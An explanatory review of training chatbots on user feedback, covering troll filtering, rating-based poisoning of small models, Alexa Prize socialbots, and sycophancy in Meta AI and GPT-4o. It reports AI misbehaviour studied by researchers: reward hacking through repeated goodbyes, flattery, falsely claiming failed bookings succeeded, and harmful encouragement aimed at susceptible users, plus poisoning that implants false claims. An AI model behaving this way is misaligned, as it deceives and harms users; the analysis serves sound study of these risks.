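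Honest users also give misleading feedback. Nie and colleagues, for example, found that people using Meta's later chatbots often gave a thumbs up to the final answer but not to the useful clarifying question that led to it. Filtering out trolls can't fix this, because ordinary users do it too.

Meta dropped positive examples from users who had sent unsafe messages. This rule filters users by how they talk, which the figures above suggest is a weak guide to whether their feedback is honest. Meta later kept adversarial examples in the data when it trained a reward model on heart emojis.

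### When a sincere minority looks like trolls

A filter that flags users who disagree with others will also flag people who disagree honestly. Suppose 100 users each rate ten replies, six of them plain answers and four of them teasing jokes. Eighty users like all ten. The other 20 like the answers but find the jokes unpleasant and rate them poorly.

A classifier trained on these ratings will predict a thumbs up for the jokes, since 80% of users liked them. It will then disagree with each of the 20 users who disliked them on four out of ten ratings. The filter removes all 20 users if its threshold is 30%. A threshold of 50% keeps them, but the combined method then removes their individual thumbs-down ratings on the jokes.

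Either way, the share of users who appear to dislike the jokes falls from 20% to zero. Before filtering, a reward model could have learned that a joke pleases 80% of people and a plain answer pleases everyone, but afterwards the two look equally good. The method can't distinguish these users from trolls who reverse four ratings out of ten, because both groups produce the same number of disagreements.

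SafetyMix can't reveal this problem because every message in it has exactly one correct label. Meta's test of the filtered thumbs couldn't either, since it used only messages on which all three crowdworkers had agreed. A filter that threw out every sincere dissenter could have scored just as well. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how researchers collect labels, argues more broadly that majority votes suppress minority views, especially on toxicity and safety, where people from different backgrounds may reasonably see the same message differently.

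In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens with real raters. They needed data in which separate quality checks had already identified the "spammers", people who answer carelessly or dishonestly. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable. One contained safety ratings from 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers.

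Three common filters judge raters by their answers, including one that scores people by how often they agree with everyone else. In tests, the filters often removed people who disagreed and kept the spammers. On the safety ratings, the best results came from removing only the 2–4% of raters with the lowest scores, although 15% were spammers. On the survey, no filter identified spammers more accurately than assuming there were none. As the filters removed more people, the average rating eventually moved away from the average among honest raters.

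Most spammers gave answers that looked much like everyone else's. Those who did stand out tended to repeat the same answer, so their answers were less random than those of honest raters. A filter that flags unusually varied answers will therefore miss most spammers.

These were mostly paid raters, and Fleisig and colleagues didn't test Ju and colleagues' method. Their results still support the objection to it and suggest that a company filtering thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should set the threshold so that it discards very few users' ratings.

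### Learning from people who are reliably wrong

*Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) proposes keeping the trolls' ratings and correcting for their habits. The idea comes from essay marking, where some graders are stricter than others. If several people grade the same essays, a statistical model of these "rater effects" can estimate each grader's habits and correct for them.

For a chatbot, several users would label each message. The model sorts the messages into two groups and estimates how likely each user is to say "safe" for a message in each group. It keeps revising both sets of estimates until they settle. The odds that a particular message is safe are then

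prior odds × the product, over its raters, of P(label | safe) / P(label | unsafe)

The prior odds that a message is safe reflect how common safe messages are. A "safe" rating from a helper who makes mistakes 5% of the time multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. An "unsafe" rating from a troll who reverses 95% of the labels multiplies them by the same factor. Once the model has learned the troll's habit, the troll's ratings are as useful as the helper's. A rating from a user who answers at random multiplies the odds by 1, so it adds no information.

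Ilagan tested this with 50 simulated users and 200 messages, each labelled by five users. When 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the model recovered the correct labels with high accuracy and always beat a majority vote. When 90% were trolls who answered mostly at random, the model was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote.

The ratings alone can't show which of the two groups is safe, so Ilagan assumes the larger one is. That is reasonable for a chatbot that rarely says anything offensive, but if a small batch happened to contain mostly unsafe messages, the model would swap the labels.

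A bigger obstacle is that the model needs several people to rate the same message. BlenderBot users rated messages in their own private conversations, so only one person could rate each message. Showing those conversations to other users would be intrusive, as Ilagan acknowledges, and collecting five labels per message would take five times as much work. Ilagan also didn't have the computing power to compare the model directly with Ju and colleagues' filters.

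The model doesn't protect sincere dissenters either, because it too assumes that each message has one correct label. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) drop that assumption and estimate a separate correct label for each group of raters. They simulated 150 raters, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, all of whom sometimes gave random answers. As the two groups disagreed on more items, older methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's opinions. NUTMEG recovered most of them, with little loss of accuracy for the majority.

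To do this, NUTMEG needs data on which group each rater belongs to, which an anonymous website doesn't usually have. Ivey and colleagues suggest that researchers could infer the groups from people's ratings. But trolls who all lied in the same way could then pass for a minority with its own opinions.

### Poisoned feedback in newer models

Trolls in SafetyMix make a classifier worse in general, but a more calculating attacker might want to change what a chatbot says about one subject and nothing else. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that someone who could only write messages and rate the replies could do this to small open language models trained on user feedback. The attack made the models more likely to endorse false claims or write insecure code.

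A few hundred malicious ratings were enough for the attack to work, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. In one multiple-choice test, the model picked the false answer 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time after training on 100 malicious ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings, being mostly about other things, don't cancel out the malicious ones.

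The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer factual questions in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, only 16% of its answers repeated the false claim. The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, simulated feedback and no filter for unreliable users. Unlike BlenderBot 3x, the models also learned directly from the ratings, without a reward model. Commercial chatbots may have defences that Hillel and colleagues couldn't test.

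The attacked models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. A company that checked only its chatbot's overall quality after each round of training could therefore miss such an attack.

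## Did competing for star ratings make the Alexa Prize bots more entertaining?

Star ratings could change a socialbot even if nobody used them to train it. Amazon sent each team its ratings and an anonymous leaderboard every day, so engineers could see what users liked and build more of it. In 2017, some of them built games, and there is good evidence that they did so to raise their ratings. The evidence that the games raised ratings, or that users valued entertainment above good conversation, is much weaker.

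### Games in the first contest

In 2017, the average number of turns per conversation jumped twice, at the end of the semifinals and in the last week of September. Khatri and colleagues link both jumps to teams that had added games and quizzes "to obtain higher ratings and longer conversation". Both times, Amazon told teams to remove these features, and it banned games and quizzes from the 2018 contest.

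The first jump came when public ratings were about to decide two of the three places in the final, which fits that motive. But Khatri and colleagues don't say which teams added games or whether those teams' ratings went up. They report only that conversations got longer, which a quiz almost guarantees because users have to answer each question. Ram and colleagues name Edina as one of a few bots that tried to lead the conversation with news, opinions and sometimes quizzes or voice games.

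Bots that offered games and stories may have changed what users wanted from other bots. Many of MILABOT's users asked for stories, and *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* suggests that they had picked up the habit from other bots, which often emphasised stories, quizzes and word games. MILABOT's team added a component called Storybot, which told a short fable only when a user asked for a story. But the paper mentions the influence of other bots only as a possibility, in a footnote, and many of MILABOT's users seemed to be children, who might have asked for stories anyway.

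### Could a bot do well without games?

MILABOT's report repeatedly notes that its best score, 3.15 stars, came without games or quizzes. But the same policy scored lower in later tests, and the three finalists averaged 3.31 in the semifinals. So a bot without games could match the average bot, but we can't tell from this whether games would have raised its score.

The 2018 ban is more informative because it applied to every team. All three finalists that year still beat the 2017 winner. Semifinal conversations also got longer, averaging 12.6 turns, up from 10.1. However, the teams had a new toolkit, and Amazon's speech recognition was making about 30% fewer word errors than at the end of the 2017 contest. These improvements could have hidden a loss from removing the games.

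The Alana team ran a more direct test in 2018 by removing parts of its bot and measuring the effect on ratings. Removing ELIZA, the question-asking program behind MILABOT's Elizabot, had the biggest effect. Alana also had more obviously entertaining material from Reddit forums for trivia and amusing observations, but its users seem to have missed the questions more. Khatri and colleagues give no figures for this test, so the difference may have been small.

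### Amazon's verdict on "user experience"

After the 2017 contest, Ram and colleagues compared how the teams built their bots with how well the bots did. They concluded that "conversational user experience" took the least effort to build and brought the largest gains. Teams that focused on the science and neglected the experience did not finish near the top.

The term covers much more than entertainment, so this doesn't necessarily mean that shallow entertainment beat serious research. The strategies Ram and colleagues discuss include remembering what a returning user liked and noticing when somebody was annoyed, which would improve almost any conversation.

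The finding is also only a correlation across 15 teams, and the review gives no figures for it. Teams that worked hard on the user experience may have been better at other things too. Elsewhere in the review, Ram and colleagues measure "conversational user experience" by the average star rating from frequent users. If they used that measure here, a link with high ratings was inevitable.

In the same analysis, teams that invested in understanding language and in knowledge of many subjects made the fewest errors and earned high ratings. Teams with a strong method for choosing among possible replies also improved their ratings. Bots that were weak at understanding users or managing the conversation got lower ratings, even if they were good at writing and choosing replies.

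Amazon's error counts fit this account. During the semifinals, its analysts judged between 20.8% and 28.6% of the bots' replies to be incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. The finalists had cut their error rate to 11.2% by the final. Their average rating rose from 2.77 to 3.45 over the whole contest. Better answers probably explain some of that rise, though the finalists changed many other things over the same months.

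### Pets, films and fried chicken

MILABOT could start a conversation with any of 40 handwritten phrases, such as "Do you have pets?" or "Do you follow the news?" For the team's two best policies, conversations that opened with animals, food or films averaged 3.17 stars, compared with 2.91 for those that opened with news or politics. Openers about travel also did badly. Because the bot picked its opener at random, users' choice of topic can't explain these differences.

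The team thought it unlikely that MILABOT was simply bad at discussing current affairs, since the bot had several components for news and politics, including one that quoted Donald Trump's tweets. The team thought a more likely explanation was that many users were children or teenagers. But having several components for a subject doesn't make a bot good at discussing it, and the team was again guessing at users' ages.

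The 0.26-star difference may also be partly luck. The test included about 400 rated conversations across the two policies. Even if all of them had opened with one of these topics, split evenly between the two groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 14. The real groups must have been smaller, because the bot also used other openers. The team also seems to have grouped the topics after seeing which ones did well, which tends to exaggerate a difference.

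Three years later, Stanford's bot, Chirpy Cardinal, showed a similar pattern. An earlier paper on the bot, also called *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, tested whether conversations that mentioned any of the 100 most common subjects got higher ratings. Fifteen subjects had a statistically significant link to higher ratings, including cats, dogs, pizza, Korean fried chicken, *Frozen 2* and Minecraft. If none of the subjects mattered, chance would produce only two or three such links.

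However, Chirpy Cardinal's users often chose the subject themselves, so people who like talking about their cats may be more generous raters. Conversations that touched on a less popular subject, with fewer than 16,000 views on Wikipedia, also did well, averaging 3.88 stars compared with 3.64 for the rest. That would fit with users preferring to talk about their own interests, whether or not those are light entertainment. But longer conversations have more chances to include an obscure subject, which could account for some of the difference.

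Amazon's figures for the later part of the 2017 contest suggest that users didn't simply prefer light topics then either. Conversations about science and technology averaged 3.60 stars, travel 3.51, films and television 3.48, business also 3.48, and the arts came last at 2.14. Travel scored well here even though MILABOT's travel openers did poorly. But a bot asking a stranger about holidays is different from a user bringing up a trip, and some bots may have known more about travel than MILABOT did.

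### What Stanford's users complained about

Stanford's researchers studied users' complaints to Chirpy Cardinal and found that many concerned basic failures of conversation. If users mainly wanted entertainment, one might expect them to complain of boredom instead.

*Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot* (See and Manning, 2021) studies the part of the bot that used a language model to chat about people's daily lives and feelings. See and Manning labelled a sample of conversations for seven kinds of bot error, including repeating itself, ignoring the user and asking a question the user had already answered. They also recorded nine ways users showed dissatisfaction, such as criticising the bot, asking what it meant or ending the conversation.

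According to a summary by Stanford AI Lab, 53% of the bot's messages contained at least one error. Even a human annotator couldn't make sense of 22% of the users' messages. Background noise and faulty speech recognition caused some of the bot's more basic mistakes, but it also made many logical errors and asked many redundant questions.

Errors made users more likely to be dissatisfied, but many carried on after one, especially if it was an illogical remark, and some kindly tried to teach the bot how the world works. Others became unhappy without any obvious error, for instance because they found a question too personal.

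See and Manning then trained a model to predict whether a message would lead the user to express dissatisfaction. It could be used to choose the message least likely to do so from several generated by the language model. Human judges found these choices better overall than messages picked at random. Stanford had not yet put the method into the live bot, so the result doesn't show that users would have given the bot more stars.

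Such a predictor would also do little to discourage illogical remarks if users rarely object to them. And because it counts leaving as a sign of dissatisfaction, it may favour messages that keep people talking even when they have a good reason to go.

A related Stanford study began with another complaint, that the bot asked too many questions. The team had designed it to ask one on every turn so that conversations wouldn't stall, but this made it hard for users to bring up what they wanted to discuss. In experiments, users took more control of the conversation when the bot asked fewer questions and when it gave opinions, such as "I like Bojack Horseman", instead of plain facts about the show. They also took more control when the bot answered with a brief "hmm" or "I see" about a third of the time than when it did so always or never.

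In the earlier Stanford paper, ratings tended to be higher when users answered yes or made comments, and lower when they gave commands or asked open questions. The Stanford team suggests that users take control when a conversation is going badly, in which case giving them less control could make matters worse. A team guided by ratings alone might have done so, on the simpler reading that people like to be led.

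### Did the bot have to agree?

A bot can also please people by agreeing with them. Stanford's team suspected that a bot with a convincing personality would sometimes need to disagree, and tested this on harmless subjects such as animals, food and working from home. Its bot, Chirpy Cardinal, asked whether the user liked something, followed one of three policies, and then asked whether the user wanted to keep sharing opinions.

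| Policy | Share of users assigned | Agreed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 50% | 58.7% ± 0.9 |
| Ask for the user's reason, then disagree | 30% | 58.7% ± 1.3 |
| Disagree, then give in after hearing the reason | 20% | 52.7% ± 3.5 |

A bot that always agreed with users did no better than one that listened before disagreeing. The Stanford team concludes that disagreement can be stimulating and that how the bot expresses it matters.

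That's encouraging, but some users may have dropped out before the bot asked its question. Chirpy Cardinal changed the subject if someone replied in fewer than four words without a phrase such as "me too". Judging by the margins of error, about 16 times as many people answered the question under the first policy as under the third, although only 2.5 times as many were assigned to it. The second policy also got fewer answers than its share of users would suggest. If disagreement put people off before they could answer, the table overstates its popularity. The test also measured willingness to continue, not star ratings.

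In *Let's Chat*, Soper, Pacquetet and colleagues (2022) studied 8,650 conversations from 2021 with one of that year's Alexa Prize finalists. They argue that a socialbot shouldn't strictly imitate people, who can be unpleasant or push back, because it is meant to be "enjoyable and entertaining". They clearly treat entertainment as a design goal, but the paper doesn't show that star ratings led anyone to adopt it.

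Their data on what users asked for are harder to interpret. About 65% of users' queries were social, such as asking for the bot's opinion, and the rest were functional, such as asking for information or asking the bot to do something. Functional queries were associated with higher ratings on average, but this may not mean that people preferred usefulness to chat. Soper and colleagues count both "Can you sing please?" and a question about who directed *Jurassic Park* as functional, so the category mixes requests for entertainment with requests for facts. They also acknowledge that the bot may have been better at handling functional queries.

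### Telling fun from good conversation

A joke or a quiz can be part of a good conversation, so the goals of entertaining users and conversing well overlap. Someone who enjoyed a quiz and wanted another chat could honestly give the bot five stars. But the contest was meant to advance research on conversation, and a quiz lets a bot control the exchange without understanding much of what the user says.

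In 2018, Amazon had trained annotators read about 15,000 conversations and answer yes or no to five questions about each reply, including whether it made sense, stayed on topic and was interesting. A reply counted as interesting if it contained new and relevant information, even if it wasn't funny. About 80% of replies made sense, but only 45% were on topic and 16% were interesting. Khatri and colleagues found that users' ratings were highest for replies that were both on topic and interesting.

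Khatri and colleagues also link quick changes of subject to lower ratings, and say that many teams had adopted this tactic and that it made users less satisfied. Competing for stars therefore didn't always lead teams to tactics that earned higher ratings. The link might not be causal, though, because a bot often changes the subject when it hasn't understood the user, and users may have disliked the misunderstanding instead.

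In 2017, Amazon employees acting as judges talked to the same 15 bots as the public and rated how coherent and engaging each conversation was. Their scores were about 20% lower than the public's on average, but they ranked the bots in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93, so the public can't have been rewarding something wildly different from what the judges valued. However, the judges gave a single rating for coherence and engagement together, so a bot could have impressed both groups by being fun. The bots also varied widely in quality, so the correlation is weak evidence of how the judges would have ranked two good bots if only one of them offered quizzes.

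A convincing test would randomly assign users to two versions of the same bot, one with games and one without. Users would give a star rating and say separately whether they had fun and whether the bot understood them. Annotators would judge the conversation outside the games for accuracy and coherence. If the version with games got more stars but did no better on understanding or coherence, the extra stars would be for entertainment. Neither Amazon's reviews nor the MILABOT and Stanford studies report such a test. The fun-fact experiment in the TaskBot Challenge came closer, but star ratings alone can't show whether users thought the conversation was better or just enjoyed the trivia.

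## Does training on users' approval make a chatbot more agreeable?

It is hard to tell from a transcript whether a chatbot agreed with someone because the person was right or because agreement earns good ratings. Researchers call the second habit *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. Sycophancy is different from friendliness, since a chatbot can criticize a bad business plan in a warm tone or endorse it in a cool one.

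Tone is much easier to measure than sycophancy, and most of the figures from real users are about tone.

### What Meta measured in BlenderBot

Xu and colleagues didn't test whether BlenderBot 3x agreed with people or flattered them more than the original did. Crowdworkers who marked a reply as bad could call it inappropriate, off topic, nonsensical or repetitive, say that it ignored the user's last message, or choose "other". A flattering reply that made sense and stayed on topic would usually have passed as good. The share of good replies rose, but that doesn't show whether the chatbot became more agreeable or flattering.

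The Alexa Prize studies don't show whether training on users' approval makes a chatbot more agreeable. Stanford's experiment with Chirpy Cardinal compared agreeing and disagreeing versions of the bot, but the researchers wrote those policies by hand rather than training them on approval.

BlenderBot's data could still answer part of the question. Meta released about 6 million messages with more than 150,000 pieces of feedback. Someone could pick out the conversations in which a user gave an opinion, label whether the bot agreed, and compare how often each kind of reply got a thumbs up. If replies that agreed got one more often, that would show that the reward favoured agreement, but not that training had made the bot more agreeable.

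Signs of approval in users' own messages can also serve as a reward. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) compares chatbots trained on different signals of this kind and shows that the choice of signal matters. With a signal that combined joy and length, 8.5% of the chatbot's messages were controversial, compared with 17% for the baseline. Avoiding controversy isn't sycophancy, and in small talk it may be an improvement. Signals that favoured getting another reply or a longer conversation tended to make the messages more controversial or unfriendly, possibly because people answer when someone provokes them.

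### How approval could turn into flattery

A mild preference among users could become a strong habit in a chatbot. Suppose people show a chatbot their weak business plans, and that 12 in 100 press thumbs up when it praises the plan, compared with 8 in 100 when it points out the flaw. Most people press nothing in either case.

A reward model trained on these reactions will score praise slightly higher. Suppose the chatbot writes four drafts of each answer and is trained to imitate the highest-scoring one. If one draft in five is flattering, at least one of the four will be flattering 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). A chatbot that learned to match the chosen drafts would flatter users in 59% of its answers, and a second round would raise that to 97%. The gap between 12 and 8 hardly matters, because the selection depends only on which draft scores higher.

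Real training usually has counterweights. Developers penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point, and they add other rewards. With a reward for helpfulness, H, and one for approval, A, the total for a reply might be

R = w_H × H + w_A × A

where w_H and w_A are the weights. A flattering reply wins if its gain in approval, multiplied by w_A, is larger than its loss in helpfulness, multiplied by w_H. If w_H is 0.7, and flattery gains two points of approval but costs one point of helpfulness, it wins whenever w_A is above 0.35.

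This protection works only if the helpfulness reward gives flattery a lower score. If the paid judges behind that reward also like flattery, nothing in the formula penalizes it.

The argument also assumes that people reward flattery, which they can do without wanting to be lied to. A user may rate an answer within seconds of reading it, but someone told that his plan is excellent may not find out otherwise for a year, so even sincere feedback can favour bad advice.

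### Hearts on Meta AI

The best experiment with real users comes from Meta AI, Meta's assistant chatbot. Users could press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they did for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get a heart.

They then trained three versions of a chatbot built on Llama 3, Meta's language model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

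| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from users, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts were rare, so a 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The moderate version's gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%. The true range is probably a bit wider, because Han and colleagues' calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many.

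The cost in helpfulness needs some interpretation too. Han and colleagues put it at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but percentages of this score don't mean much because its zero point is arbitrary. The helpfulness model learned from pairs of replies by the Bradley–Terry method, in which only the difference between two scores matters. The probability that an annotator prefers reply 1 to reply 2 is

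1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline. For a typical pair of replies, that corresponds to a 56% chance that an annotator would prefer the baseline's. For the moderate version, the figure is 52%. These are modest losses. Still, Han and colleagues claim in their introduction that the extra hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", and their own results don't support that.

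The most visible change was in the chatbot's tone, which became more "positive and bubbly", with more exclamation marks. Its replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Han and colleagues didn't measure whether the chatbot also agreed with people more. They ran an automatic test of sentiment and read through examples. One of the high-scoring replies they print uses street slang to urge someone to leave "the thug life" behind. It is very encouraging but doesn't endorse what the person is doing, so a reply can score well by being kind without being sycophantic.

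Two weaknesses of the reward model allow more sycophancy. It was bad at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so a pleasant reply could score just as well if it was false. It also sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request.

### Learning to say goodbye

People often sent a heart as they were leaving, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one as the average message. In an example of reward hacking, the aggressive version learned to say goodbye over and over, even to a user who was typing gibberish.

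Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but the moderate version seems to show some too. It got about a third of the aggressive version's gain in hearts and more than 60% of its increase in the use of "bye". Both versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one of the paper's comparisons between the moderate version and the baseline, a user says hello, and in the higher-scoring reply the chatbot says it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day.

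The reward model had looked reliable beforehand because, across ten earlier chatbots, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from users. But Meta hadn't trained any of those ten specifically to win hearts. A high score among them probably meant that people liked the chatbot for ordinary reasons, which is no longer safe to assume once a chatbot is trained to raise the score.

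### Why Meta's character chatbots don't train directly on thumbs

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues improved the model behind these characters over 15 versions. They also trained other models to predict users' thumbs up. In a small study, the predictions correlated highly with the scores of a reward model trained on annotators' preferences. But Nie and colleagues judged the predictions unsuitable as a direct reward, because a model could learn to exploit several biases in them.

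One bias is the farewell problem again. Users tend to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. Nie and colleagues call these phrases flattery and compare the effect to sycophancy in ChatGPT. The comparison seems weak, since a polite goodbye doesn't mislead anybody, and Meta AI's "bye" is a closer parallel. Another bias is that people often don't rate clarifying questions, which led the models to prefer long answers over questions.

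The models could also predict thumbs up or thumbs down from the type of conversation and ignore the reply, because the balance of ratings differed between, for example, romantic role-play and requests for images. They relied too much on how happy the user had sounded earlier, too. Both shortcuts make the reward less informative, but neither should by itself make a chatbot more flattering. When training compares several replies to the same message, a bonus that depends only on the earlier conversation is the same for all of them.

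Nie and colleagues give no figures for any of these biases, so we can't tell how much each would have changed the chatbot.

They also cite the "failure of the V12 experiment" as a reason for keeping predicted thumbs out of the direct reward. V12 was the November 2024 version. Meta routinely has a reward model choose between the new and old versions' replies to the same prompt. It chose V12's reply 70.7% of the time on conversations from the public, an unusually high share, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from Meta's internal testers. In a week-long trial, users came back about as often as before, but those who used V12 used it 2.9% less (give or take 2.7 points).

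It's unclear what role users' thumbs played in this. Nie and colleagues think training overfitted a reward model to conversations from the public. But the win rates come from a preference model that learned from paid annotators' judgements of replies in those conversations, not from users' thumbs. Nie and colleagues describe their reward in general as a combination of this preference model and predicted user reactions, so V12 may have trained on predicted thumbs, but they never say that it did. V12 is therefore good evidence that training a chatbot too hard to score well on a reward model can backfire, but weak evidence about the effect of thumbs.

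### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT is the clearest public case of a chatbot becoming sycophantic. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

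In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it routinely used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the update had introduced an extra reward signal based on those ratings.

OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. But the update also included fresher data and changes to memory, among other things. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

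Each change had looked beneficial separately, and the formula above shows how that can happen. Suppose again that the flattering reply is one point less helpful than the honest one, and that helpfulness has a weight of 0.7, so the flattering reply loses 0.7. If a new signal with a weight of 0.2 favours flattery by two points, it adds 0.4, and the honest reply still scores higher. Two such signals together add 0.8, and the flattering reply scores higher. This is an illustration, because OpenAI hasn't published its weights. It also hasn't published a measurement of the sycophancy or a comparison with the same update without the thumbs ratings.

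OpenAI's checks missed the problem because users liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, and it relied on the positive results from a small A/B test. These tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people give flattery a thumbs up, a company that trains a chatbot on approval can make it more flattering, and a test based on approval will then count the change as an improvement.

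After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results are good, and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Neither statement includes results from these plans. Other companies did take note of the episode. Nie and colleagues cite it in their March 2026 report to explain the problem with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

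### Simulated users who reward bad advice

OpenAI's update changed several things at once. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied approval alone by training chatbots on simulated feedback. The chatbots started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the paper's scenarios. Other language models played the users and judged how pleased those users would be.

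The chatbot talked with simulated users, and the researchers selected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They then used a method called KTO to make the well-rated replies more likely and the badly rated ones less likely, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot. KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two replies to the same message.

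Williams and colleagues tried four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy-like chats.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Political questions.** The chatbot agreed with users quite often even before training. Afterwards it agreed with extreme views too.
- **Bookings.** The booking tool failed, which users couldn't see. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk people out of the trip.
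- **Advice on risky choices.** Users were undecided about something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, so more of them went ahead.

Only the first two are sycophancy. The other two are deception and manipulation, which earned approval in the same way.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. That isn't realistic for therapy, where many people value hearing a hard truth, so the researchers repeated the therapy scenario with a mixed population. As few as 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their backgrounds included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to give these users harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice.

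A chatbot earns the most reward by treating the two groups differently. Out of 100 users, a chatbot that never encourages drug use pleases 98, one that always does pleases two, and one that does so only with the susceptible users pleases all 100. Williams and colleagues report that the result held even when the backgrounds didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

The study's weakness is that Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harm. The results show what training can do with such feedback, but not how many real people give it. The researchers call the risky-choices scenario unrealistic, and they tested the 2% case only in the therapy scenario. The conversations lasted one or two turns. No real people took part because, the researchers say, using them would have been costly and could have raised ethical problems.

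"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" argues that a chatbot can learn manipulative behaviour even if only a tiny minority of users are susceptible to it. That is a strong reply to the objection that most people aren't susceptible. But a chatbot can target a minority only if their messages reveal their susceptibility and they leave enough feedback to learn from. The paper's simulation had plentiful ratings, while Meta AI's users sent a heart for one message in a thousand. At that rate, hearts from 2% of users would appear on about two messages per 100,000, if those users sent hearts as often as everyone else. A company with hundreds of millions of users might still have plenty of examples, but the pattern would be harder for a reward model to learn.

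### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | Real users? | Was approval the only difference? | Change reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (BlenderBot 3x) | Yes | No | More replies judged good; no test of agreement |
| Han and colleagues (Meta AI) | Yes, at random | Yes | Brighter tone, more goodbyes |
| Nie and colleagues (V12) | Yes, at random | No | Less use, after heavy optimisation |
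| OpenAI (GPT-4o) | Yes | No | Flattery and harmful validation |
| Williams and colleagues | No | Yes | Agreement, lies and targeted encouragement |

Han and colleagues have the most reliable result, because they compared otherwise identical chatbots on real users. They showed that rewarding approval can change a chatbot's manner, and that training will reinforce behavior that scores well only because of quirks in the reward signal. Williams and colleagues isolated the cause just as well and observed sycophancy, but with simulated users. The GPT-4o episode makes it more plausible that training on real users' approval also produces sycophancy, although OpenAI's account doesn't settle how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

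Meta could have supplied most of the missing evidence by giving its three versions questions in which the user states something false and counting how often each one agreed with the false statement. Training on approval seems likely to encourage sycophancy, but none of the work in the table has measured how much of it a given weight on real users' approval produces.

### Keeping approval in check

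The usual remedy is to combine approval with other rewards, but its success depends partly on whether the rewards are applied to the same replies. Han and colleagues gave each reward its own set of prompts, so in training the helpfulness model didn't score the replies that the chatbot wrote to get hearts. For future work, they suggest counting hearts only if the reply also scores high on helpfulness. That could well stop the chatbot from saying goodbye too early, since annotators are unlikely to find a premature goodbye helpful.

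Relying on annotators' preferences would do less to prevent flattery if annotators like flattery too. There is a hint of this in Nie and colleagues' figures. The share of replies with a positive sentiment rose from 47.3% in the first version to 55.6% in the seventh, all before the public launch, when the public had used the model only in small trials. The chatbot therefore became more upbeat without ratings from millions of users. Annotators' preferences were the main reward, but we don't know that they caused the rise.

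Developers can also limit how far training goes. Han and colleagues tried several weights and favoured the moderate one. After V12, Nie and colleagues set a 65% ceiling on a new version's win rate, which is how often the reward model rates its replies as better. The evidence for that number is thin. Two of their most successful versions, V11 and V14, exceeded it on conversations from the public, at 66.5% and 68.1%, although Nie and colleagues say that V14 kept to the limit. V12 stood out more for the gap between its win rates on public and internal conversations, which was 27 points, compared with 11 for V14 and 3 for V11. A large gap may be the better warning sign, though one failed version is little evidence.

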